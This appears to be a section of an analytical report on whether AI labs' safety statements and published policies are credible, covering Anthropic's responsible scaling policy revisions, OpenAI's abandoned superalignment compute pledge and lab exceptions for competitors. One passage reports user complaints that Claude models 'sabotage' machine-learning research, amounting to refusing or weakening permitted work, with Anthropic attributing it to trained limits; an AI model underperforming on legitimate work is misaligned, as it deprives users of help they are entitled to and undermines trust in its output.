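| A statement of concern | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| No statement | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| A costly step | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.86 |
| No costly step | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.31 |

When nearly every lab expresses concern, a lab's silence changes an observer's belief about whether it is serious much more than a statement of concern would. Skipping a burdensome step doesn't prove that a lab is acting in bad faith, because the step is burdensome for serious labs too, and 40 percent of them don't take it.

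Repeating a statement adds little evidence that a lab is committed to it. If each statement were separate evidence, about fifteen would match one step that requires a sacrifice, but a lab that has published one such statement can publish fourteen more without sacrificing anything further.

The result also depends on what else the lab gains from the step. Suppose holding back the model also saves the lab from an embarrassing scandal, so that half of unserious labs would do it too. The observer's belief that the lab is serious then rises only to 0.55, about the same as after a statement. A serious lab gives up just as much as before, but the step is now weaker evidence that a lab is serious.

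### When a promise holds

A serious lab can still break a promise, since circumstances change and so do the people in charge. If it is deciding by self-interest, it will keep the promise only when

probability of being caught × loss if caught > gain from breaking the promise

Suppose a lab has promised not to release a model for three months. If it broke the promise, there would be a 50% chance of outsiders finding out, which would cost it $2 billion in lost customers, staff and trust. The expected loss from breaking the promise is therefore $1 billion. The lab would keep the promise if an early release would bring in $400 million, but not if it would bring in $3 billion.

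Some promises fail as commitments because nobody outside the lab could detect a breach. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but that condition depends on a belief inside the company. If Anthropic carried on, outsiders could not tell whether it had broken its word or had never come to that belief.

An agreement to pause has a similar weakness. Anthropic, quoted in Quartz, says that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because whoever continues could inherit the lead. In the inequality, the probability of being caught is low and the gain from defecting is very large.

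The gain from breaking a promise can also grow after a lab makes it. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $65 billion in August 2026. A model that raises revenue by a tenth for three months would have been worth about $25 million at the start of that period and $1.6 billion at the end. The penalty grows too, because a larger company has more customers and goodwill to lose, but it may not grow as fast as the gain.

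In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss this problem for countries, asking how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A public promise works only if even a highly aggressive government would lose more by breaking it than it could hope to gain. Otherwise such a government could pretend to be restrained until it had the technology, then break the promise. They call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a government's intentions can change because new people take over or because power changes the people who hold it.

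Both problems apply to companies. Patell and Guest point out that sums that are large today could seem trivial after very fast economic growth, so a lab that expects to build superintelligence may not care much about a penalty that looks large now. The audience may also fail to impose the penalty. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign rival if the United States benefited, and shareholders might be just as forgiving of a lab whose broken promise made them richer.

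Patell and Guest also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, actions that make a promise difficult or impossible to break. Few published lab policies offer such guarantees. Anthropic, for example, can rewrite its safety framework, and lists three new versions that took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026.

### "Decoding Intentions" and the OpenAI board

In October 2023 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), which applies these ideas to AI. The paper is mainly for policymakers who need to judge what governments and companies intend to do with the technology. It defines costly signals as statements or actions that will hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backs down, and describes four kinds.

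| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate AI models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in facilities for testing AI |
| Installment costs | Repeatedly, in the future | Continuing checks on AI systems, or accounting for the chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it may earn the money back | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

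The four kinds work in different ways. Money already spent on a test facility is evidence that a lab cares about testing, but it gives the lab no reason to act on the results, because the money is gone either way. Tying hands changes the lab's future incentives, but only if somebody notices a breach and punishes it. CSET's examples include policy statements by a single government or company, which may carry no penalty if broken. Reducible costs, such as research into how models work, are easier for an unserious lab to take on, because the research could also lead to better products.

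One of the paper's three case studies is about companies that release large language models. It contrasts the launch of ChatGPT, which it links to "frantic corner-cutting" among competitors, with Anthropic's decision to delay Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. The paper classes this delay as an installment cost. The delay was also a reasonable signal by Spence's test, because waiting would have been harder for a company whose main aim was to win the market.

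Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, was also on OpenAI's board. That November, the New York Times reported that Sam Altman had complained to her about it. In an email to colleagues, he said that he had reprimanded her and that the paper was dangerous for the company while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Toner defended it as academic work. Altman thought that criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight. The theory would predict this, because a director has reasons not to criticise OpenAI, while readers expect criticism from a rival.

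The board fired Altman on 17 November, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within five days, and Toner left the board. She later said that Altman misled other directors after the paper appeared to try to push her out. The paper was therefore part of the dispute, but there is no good evidence that it was the main cause. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety.

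The affair also illustrates the type shift problem. Of the four directors who removed Altman, only one was still on the board when he came back. Anyone who had relied on the old board to enforce OpenAI's promises now had to judge a different group of people.

### Did Anthropic call for a pause?

In June 2026 many readers thought that Anthropic had asked the world to stop developing frontier AI. A typical headline, from The Next Web, was "Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI". Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) described the company's text, "When AI builds itself", as a call for the major labs to slow down or temporarily stop.

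ControlAI, a group that campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, disagreed. Its *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* points out that Anthropic had only said it would be good for the world to have the option to pause. The group considers the vagueness deliberate. In its view, Anthropic and OpenAI express some concern to please people who worry about AI and optimism to please investors, but make "no concrete commitments" to either. It also quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who told CNN "We're going to keep building it" when asked whether the industry should slow down.

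ControlAI is right about the wording. The sentence that Scientific American quotes in full begins "We believe it would be good for the world to have the option", so it states a belief about what would be good for the world. Anthropic could train a larger model the next day without contradicting it. A lab that wasn't serious could also have published it and benefited from the headlines about a pause.

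Some people who replied to ControlAI online objected that wanting an option to pause is a clear position, even if it differs from wanting a pause. Someone who expects AI to go well with sensible precautions could see the option as one of those precautions and still think that stopping now would be a terrible mistake. Others said that ControlAI had cut Clark's interview short, leaving out his later remarks about easing off the accelerator.

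According to Quartz, Anthropic promised to hold conversations over the coming months with policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies, and to publish the results. This is a commitment because outsiders can see whether the results appear, although "the coming months" is a loose deadline. But meetings and a report cost a company of Anthropic's size very little, and an unserious lab might welcome the publicity. ControlAI was wrong to say that there were no commitments, but this one should barely change the view of an observer who began with even odds that Anthropic was serious.

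Anthropic has made a bigger promise, according to *Claude is now helping build the next Claude*, an article on the small news site TokenFeed. It reportedly said it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. If that paraphrase is accurate, the commitment is conditional, and its expected cost depends on how likely the condition is to be met. If a pause would cost $10 billion and there is a 1 percent chance that rivals will agree to it, the expected cost is only $100 million. An offer like this is more convincing if the lab also works to make the condition come true, for example by helping to build ways to check that others have stopped.

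It is harder to judge whether the vagueness was deliberate. Some of the people who replied thought Anthropic simply did not know how soon AI would be able to build its own successors or what its rivals would do, so a firm promise could turn out to be foolish. Another possibility, based on Crawford and Sobel's model, is that a company with mixed motives may be unable to say anything precise that others would believe. A reader can't tell these explanations from ControlAI's using the text alone, because all three would lead to the same vague sentences.

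Later conduct is better evidence. ControlAI predicted that "little will change in terms of actions". By December Anthropic had promised to give outside evaluators access and announced a six-week delay to its next model. This counts against the prediction, though ControlAI can fairly reply that Anthropic was still developing more capable AI. The June text should get little credit for these steps, since it did not commit the company to either.

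### Calvin's list and Amodei's

The October dispute was about conduct from the start. Politico had just published Anthropic's draft federal AI bill, which many safety advocates disliked. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the response from Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino agreed that parts of the draft needed work and promised to revise some of the wording. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, thought this was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue.

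Calvin asked what kind of company Anthropic was and listed nine things it had done that seemed at odds with its warnings. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), he suggested that if OpenAI had done the same things, Anthropic's staff would have treated them as proof of greed. This comparison is a good way to check the staff for bias, though it can't show whether they would have been right about OpenAI.

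Amodei replied on X on 21 October. He thanked Calvin and accepted that some of the items were mistakes, but said that the sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety over the same year "far outweigh the list you've made". He then listed nine of these. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Calvin's list in full and summarises Amodei's.

Neither man sorted his list by the tests above. The ratings below are judgements, and some are debatable.

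| Calvin's item | Cost to Anthropic | Can Anthropic reverse it? | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team designing its own chips | High | Yes, at a loss | Cheaper computing |
| Deals for $500 billion of computing power | Very high | Not easily | Demand from customers |
| Claude "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks | Low | Yes | Saves staff time |
| Heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research | High | Yes | Competition |
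| An RSP without unilateral promises to slow or stop | Some trust | Yes | Flexibility |
| A weaker compliance framework beside the RSP | Some trust | Yes | Flexibility |
| A letter to Congress blaming "misconfiguration" for hacking by Claude | Some trust | Anthropic later walked it back | An honest misjudgement |
| The remark "you can't do safety from second place" | Almost none | Yes | A long-held strategy |
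| The draft bill | Some trust | Yes, while it is a draft | Winning votes in Congress |

| Amodei's item | Cost to Anthropic | Can Anthropic reverse it? | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for SB 53 and other state laws | Political risk | Not once a law has passed | Rules that suit large companies |
| Strict biological safeguards | Lost customers | Yes | Avoiding blame for an attack |
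| Holding Mythos back until June | Part of its lead | No, the time has gone | Avoiding blame; publicity |
| The essay "Policy on the AI Exponential" | Political friction | Yes | Reputation |
| The dispute with the Pentagon | Government business | Partly | Reputation with staff |
| Support for export controls | Political friction | Yes | Holding back Chinese rivals |
| No sales to firms under Chinese control | Lost revenue | Yes | Holding back Chinese rivals |
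| Long reports on its models and their risks | Staff time, bad publicity | Not once published | Legal duties, in part |
| A 5 percent stock contribution to a public benefit fund | High | Probably not | Goodwill before the share sale |

The Mythos delay is the best evidence on Amodei's list. Anthropic had models of this class in February but did not release one to the public until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, it gave access only to a few organisations that were using the models to defend against cyberattacks. Amodei said the delay probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Constantin notes that in October Anthropic said a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic therefore kept Mythos from general sale for about half the time it was clearly ahead of this competitor in that skill.

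An unserious lab might also have delayed the release, to avoid blame for a wave of cyberattacks. But it would have been tempted to release the model sooner with weaker safeguards, so the delay is some evidence that the lab is serious.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is also hard to explain as a search for profit, but it is weaker evidence of how seriously the company takes catastrophic risk, since it concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons. The biological safeguards cost Anthropic sales, because competitors sometimes cite them as a reason not to use Claude. But Amodei said the company had blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons, so even a company that cared only about profit would have a reason to keep some safeguards. Anthropic can loosen its safeguards at any time, so they become more convincing evidence of commitment the longer it keeps them.

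Other items on his list support his case less. An essay that asks for stricter laws is a statement, and whether it hurts the lab depends on the reaction. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes Amodei's proposals as going far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicts new accusations of self-interest. Those accusations would hurt Anthropic, but a lab gives up less by asking for a law that nobody expects to pass than by asking for one that might soon apply.

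Export controls and the refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled firms have an obvious commercial benefit if they work. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that the American labs' warnings have come while cheaper Chinese models are reducing their advantage. But the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that the export controls have backfired by pushing China to build its own chip industry. If so, the controls don't help Anthropic much, and self-interest is a weaker explanation for its support of them.

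Mowshowitz accepts that the nine decisions were expensive and doesn't regard any of them as a "nefarious" scheme. He thinks other legitimate considerations, some of which the public can't easily see, forced Anthropic to make several of them. This makes the list hard for outsiders to use as evidence, because they need to know what an unserious company would have done under the same pressure.

Calvin's list also has weak items. Amodei said that the first four were ordinary business and predated his call to slow down. He is largely right by the test in the worked example. A company needs chips and computing power whether it wants to lead on safety from the frontier or only wants to win, so an observer can't tell its aim from its purchases.

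The computing deals also make it harder for Anthropic to keep a promise to slow down. They bind it, in Schelling's sense, to pay for the capacity whether or not it slows down, and the research group Epoch AI describes investors who appear willing to lend against the company's commitment to make long-term payments. Before the deals, a slower year would have meant lower growth, but now it could also mean trouble paying suppliers, so Anthropic has more to gain from breaking the promise.

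Amodei defended the changes to the RSP and the separate compliance framework as necessary for flexibility. There is a good case for flexibility in a fast-moving field, but a company gives it up when it binds itself to a commitment. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the remark about second place and the draft bill better, and took responsibility. Mowshowitz reads him as also suggesting that a company that never made such errors would be spending too much effort avoiding them.

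Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic has been willing to lose money for safety, and Calvin's nine items don't refute that. But Calvin was mostly worried about what the company will do when the stakes are higher, and its past losses won't stop it from changing course. Of Amodei's nine items, only the state laws clearly give someone outside the company the power to punish it later.

It can be hard to infer a lab's motive from its actions, as a more recent case shows. In November a former contractor for Anthropic, Pietro Schirano, complained that Claude models try to sabotage machine learning research "at every stage". *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) quotes a spokesperson's reply that Anthropic doesn't degrade answers about AI research when people use the models, but that it had limited some research skills while training Fable 5.2,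 including writing kernels, the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. The limits fit Anthropic's stated wish to slow the automation of AI research, and they annoy paying customers, but they also make Claude less useful to anyone trying to build a competitor.

Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators is easier to interpret, because it affects whether outsiders would catch the company breaking its other promises. Amodei wrote in November that the company had begun working with such evaluators. Anthropic could still end the arrangement, but people would probably notice if the evaluators left, and the company would have to explain why.

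## Have labs kept the safety promises they published?

Labs have kept only some of the safety promises they published. Anthropic introduced demanding safeguards in 2025 when its policy called for them, but in 2026 it withdrew a promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power for research on controlling superintelligence, but closed the team responsible less than a year later.

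A lab breaks a promise if it acts against the text while the text still applies. It can also revise the text first, either openly, by saying what it is removing and why, or quietly, by publishing the new text without pointing out the changes. People who relied on the old promise may lose out either way, but they at least know about an open revision.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The first version of the RSP, Anthropic's safety framework, took effect on 19 September 2023. It defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by an AI model. It also set up a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was not yet a serious danger. A model would reach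 ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

Anthropic planned to test a model each time its "effective compute" quadrupled. Effective compute counts better training methods as extra computing power. The tests were supposed to start giving a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Suppose the warning level is 100 units and the danger starts at 600. A test at 99 units would give no warning, but the next test, at 396, would give one before the model reached 600.

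If a test gave a warning before the next level's protections against theft were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If it found that the test had been too cautious, it could continue after writing a better test and updating the policy. Otherwise it would wait until the protections were in place. If the model had already passed the danger threshold, Anthropic would lock it down immediately, and senior staff would decide whether to delete it.

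Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It allowed one exception, "a situation of extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. An ordinary competitor would not have qualified. In a footnote about measuring a model's danger, Anthropic wrote that it would not be acceptable for its own models to be dangerous just because other companies' models were.

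Anthropic never bound itself completely, because it could always amend the policy if its board approved the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. But it presented the pause as a serious promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written after the British government had called for such policies, describes the company's rules as ones "we are unilaterally adopting" and the pause as perhaps their most notable aspect. GovAI also describes the policy's first version as a commitment to pause.

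### Small breaches and quiet changes

After a year, Anthropic checked its own record and admitted several lapses besides the late round of tests. Some tests left out basic ways to bring out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. In one subject area, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk. Failing to establish the margin seems more serious than the three-day delay, because without it nobody can tell whether quadrupling is a safe interval between tests.

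Version 2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 15 October 2024 and was stricter in one way. Previously, a model moved up a level if it did too well on particular tests. Now Anthropic had to make the case that a model was well below the danger threshold, and treat it as dangerous if it couldn't. The new version also retained a promise to pause training if the company's security was not good enough for the model.

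But Anthropic now said in a footnote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger. In that case, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. This went against the principle of the 2023 footnote. The policy also no longer included the pledge to manage the company's finances to allow for a pause.

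Anthropic mentioned neither change in its changelog of what it considered the most notable differences. It published the whole text, so a careful reader could have found both. But in the opening summary it still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and it repeated this in the May 2025 version. Someone who read only the summaries would have thought the 2023 promise was intact.

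The loss of the financial pledge matters more now that Anthropic has $500 billion of computing deals to pay for. If Anthropic still had to plan its finances around a possible pause, it would have had to explain how those deals fitted the plan.

Anthropic made two further changes in 2025 and recorded both. In March it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. The promise was meant to stop the company from building a model first and deciding afterwards what counted as too dangerous. Anthropic had come to think it added needless complexity, because dangerous abilities don't develop in neat groups.

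The May change concerned theft by insiders. The 2024 version of the ASL-3 security standard required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that biological misuse was more likely to come from many users getting round a model's safeguards than from an employee stealing the model. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month it first had to meet it.

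### The time the policy worked

That month Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that its new model could help someone build a biological weapon. The policy required the safeguards even though Anthropic had not shown that the model could do so.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the later rewrite of the policy, describes the effect in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Making them hard to get around required good research, but engineers also had to build them into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get the same filters running on partners' platforms. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions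 about what was dangerous. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved this level of protection without something very much like the RSP.

He is less sure that it was worth the effort. He worries that the policy led Anthropic to concentrate on preventing theft of its models and neglect duller security improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack. Still, the episode is good evidence that a published promise can change what a lab does, because Anthropic kept its promise even though doing so annoyed customers and took a lot of staff time. By the company's account, though, the burden was reasonable, so the episode doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if the only way to comply had been to stop training.

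### Version 3

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3, which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide list is more ambitious, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow it if other companies don't.

| Version | On pausing | On competitors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safeguards fall behind | Looser rules only in an "extreme emergency" |
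| 2.0, October 2024 | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
| 3.0, February 2026 | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed", but only in certain situations | On the industry-wide safeguards: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |

Anthropic mainly argued that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one company paused to improve its safeguards and the rest did not, it said, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

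In a post explaining the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that its thresholds had also influenced others less than it had hoped. It had expected that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. Meanwhile, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

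The ambiguity explains why the thresholds failed to persuade Washington, but not why Anthropic could not go on applying them to itself. The 2024 rules already covered the case where the company couldn't tell whether a model was dangerous, and those rules had worked the year before. The difficulty was meeting the requirements of the next levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the government.

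Karnofsky writes more frankly that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and that people generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers at that point. He saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time except by pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. He did not think Anthropic should do either while its competitors carried on.

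This is also the best argument against the rewrite. Anthropic gave up its promise when it started to expect that keeping it would be expensive. People wanted a commitment to pause because they feared that a lab would find good reasons not to pause when the time came. Anthropic did find reasons, and some may be right, but an employee who joined because of the 2023 text, or a lawmaker who thought it made regulation less urgent, did not get what they were relying on.

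Karnofsky replies that nobody should have treated the policy as unchangeable. He thinks people should judge a change on its merits rather than presume that any loosening is dishonourable. If he had held that presumption himself, he says, he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy in 2023. He accepts that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic is responsible for that.

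However, he goes too far in writing that Anthropic always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The 2024 version included this warning, but the 2023 exception was for a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, not merely a competitor with weaker safeguards. METR, the nonprofit that developed the idea of such policies with Karnofsky, suggested a broader exception in 2023, but Anthropic did not include it in its first version.

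Karnofsky also says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies. He wanted them to make companies work harder on safeguards, test rules that governments might adopt, and build agreement about the risks. He is describing his own aims, and he didn't join Anthropic full-time until 2025. Anthropic singled out the pause when it described the policy in 2023, so outsiders had good reason to think the pause mattered.

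In its favour, Anthropic made this change openly and published its reasons. It also rejected the easier option of defining the higher safety levels so weakly that it could always comply. That would have kept the wording of the promise but made the promise worthless, and outsiders might have taken years to notice.

### Is anything in version 3 a commitment?

Some critics say labs have not kept their promises. Anthropic can change its safety policy whenever its board agrees, and the goals in its safety roadmap are explicitly not hard commitments. A general requirement that a developer should make "a strong argument" that its models are safe has replaced many of the detailed requirements. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide whether the argument is strong enough. Critics point out that a company that badly wants to release a model can nearly always convince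 itself that the model is safe.

This is close to the truth about pausing, but too sweeping for the policy as a whole. Anthropic promises to publish a risk report every three to six months, commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year, and publish policy changes by the date they take effect. Outsiders can check whether it does these things. In each report, it must also explain why it believes its models' benefits justify their risks. If it relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

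Under version 3, no bad report automatically stops a release, and the policy's defenders see this as an advantage. Under the old policy, concluding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced the company to stop training, so the people assessing the model had a strong reason to conclude that it hadn't. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure distorting Anthropic's risk assessments as the company prepared for the higher levels. Defenders argue that staff can be more honest in a report when they know it won't automatically halt the company, and that regular reports open to outside criticism restrain a lab more than a pause clause nobody would ever use.

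The first year gives this view some support. In August 2026 Anthropic raised one of its own risk ratings, and METR publicly doubted the company's claim that its models were still below an early warning threshold. Under the old policy, admitting to a higher risk could have had serious consequences for Anthropic, and the company might have avoided doing it.

Telling people about a risk reduces it only if somebody responds. Readers of a risk report can complain, resign or ask for a law, but Anthropic can choose whether to listen to them. A lab could both publish honest reports and let an outside body decide when the reported risks are serious enough to require a pause. That way, the people writing the reports would not also be deciding the company's schedule.

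The requirement for outside review is also limited. Anthropic must obtain a review only if a report both covers a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, and leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company, and they can publish anything except confidential information. To its credit, Anthropic had METR do the August review before it considered any of its models highly capable.

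Anthropic has kept revising the policy, strengthening some commitments and weakening others. In April it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and to approve the reviewers. In July it began requiring itself to disclose, in general terms, when it has cut something from a public report. The same update reduced the group of employees who must see the full report from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic said that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. This may well be true, but the employees with regular clearance were also best placed to notice if the public version was misleading.

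### Promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to Version 3 about competitors still contains some promises to delay. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it promises to delay until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with a highly capable model can make such an argument, Anthropic promises to match their overall safety or delay until it can.

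Because the second promise depends on every such competitor, a single careless company would release Anthropic from it, and so would a lack of strong evidence about any of them. Suppose there are four competitors, and each has an 80 percent chance of being safe enough. If these chances are independent, the probability that all four are safe enough is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent.

In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay in what may be the most likely situation, where several labs are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Since April, it has made clear that it could still choose to pause. In the July version, it writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover, but nobody outside the company could show that it had failed to consider a pause. In November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold for AI-driven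 acceleration of research, which is meant to match its definition of a highly capable model. This did not oblige it to delay, because it would also have needed clear evidence that it was well ahead of other labs.

Other labs have made similar exceptions. In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI said it could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, then announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind was vaguer. In February 2025 it presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted them too.

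Meta's exception is easier to miss because it is in a definition. Under its February 2025 framework, a model reaches the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a competitor has already released a model that could do the same harm, Meta's model is no longer unique, so the promise to stop developing it may not apply. Anthropic had ruled out this reasoning in its 2023 footnote, to avoid what it called a "race to the bottom".

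A lab has good reason to want such an exception. If a dangerous ability is already freely available, one company's restraint may protect nobody and badly hurt its business. But when all the leading labs have exceptions, one can weaken its safeguards, a second can cite the first to do the same, and a third can cite both. Each can truthfully say that it followed its policy, even though the public has lost the protection it thought it had. Under its conditions, OpenAI would at least have to announce what it was doing.

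These exceptions are also hard to reconcile with the Seoul agreement of May 2024, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all joined. The agreement stated no exception for competitors, but the four companies can still claim to comply because each can change its own thresholds.

By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause near danger thresholds, according to reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's safety index. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". Axios, which reported the finding in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, notes that the institute campaigns for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. But anyone can confirm the finding about Anthropic by comparing the versions of its published commitments.

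### OpenAI's 20 percent

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work on aligning superintelligence, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by that date, to be used over four years. This looked better than most safety promises because it specified an amount and a period, and the team's leaders would notice if the computing power did not arrive.

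The pledge was less generous than it sounded, because the 20 percent was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If OpenAI later had ten times as much, the pledge would amount to 2 percent of it. The announcement also left unclear how much the team should get each year, and outsiders couldn't measure what the team received.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. That month Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests and that the team had never come close to receiving 20 percent. Fortune also reported that the team was never told clearly how to calculate the figure.

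OpenAI could argue that the four years don't end until July 2027, and that work by its other safety teams should count. To support this, it would have to publish how much computing power those teams have used. Without such figures, the testimony of the people involved suggests that OpenAI broke the promise rather than revising it, since it never announced a change. That is a clearer failure than Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge, even though the pause pledge mattered more.

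Outsiders could check a pledge like this more easily if the lab published how it divides its computing power. Anthropic began releasing such figures in September 2026. Figures like these are self-reported, but they would make it harder for a lab to promise a fifth of its computing power and deliver much less.

### The promise nobody published

Some of Anthropic's early supporters believe it also promised not to push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of Anthropic's first investors, understood this to be its policy. The writer Gwern Branwen spoke to Dario Amodei in October 2022 and came away with a similar impression. As Branwen remembers it, Anthropic would build models at the frontier for safety research, but would release only second-best ones and wait for a competitor to go first.

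Anthropic's early conduct fitted this account. It held back the first Claude until another company had released something similar, and Claude 2 was weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. Then in March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as more capable than its rivals' models, and it has often led the field since. Some of those who thought Amodei had made a promise believe he broke it.

Some Anthropic employees have said in conversation that there was never an explicit commitment, though holding back may have been a priority for a time. The closest public text is the 2023 statement of its core views, where the company said it would be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. This is too vague to settle the matter, since a company could think carefully about releasing the world's best model and still release it.

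Amodei may have described a plan that his listeners heard as a promise. He may have made a real promise and later changed his mind, or he may have chosen words that would reassure investors without binding him. The known facts fit all three explanations. Two people independently remember something similar, which makes a simple mishearing less likely, but they could both have drawn the same wrong conclusion from an ambiguous answer.

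In the argument over the pause, by contrast, people on both sides can quote the same sentences and disagree only about whether Anthropic was right to remove them. A newcomer can read both versions in an afternoon and form an opinion. In the argument over the frontier, neither Amodei nor his critics can prove whether he made the promise he is accused of breaking, so a newcomer has to decide whose memory to trust.

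Anthropic could also change course more easily when it had published nothing. When it dropped the pause, its rules required it to get the board's approval, publish the new version and record the change. But it had no published rule on leading the frontier before it released Claude 3 Opus, so it did not have to tell anyone that its approach had changed. The people most affected, who had invested or taken jobs partly because of what they had heard in private, found out from a product launch.

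## How do outside bodies score what labs say and do?

Few people have time to compare every version of a lab's policies with what the lab later did, so most rely on outside bodies to do it. Some of these bodies turn a lab's promises into a checklist and look for evidence that it kept each one. Others ask a panel of experts to grade several labs, or test the argument in a single document, such as a risk report. All of them find it easier to measure how open a lab is than how safe it is.

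### A checklist for promises to the White House

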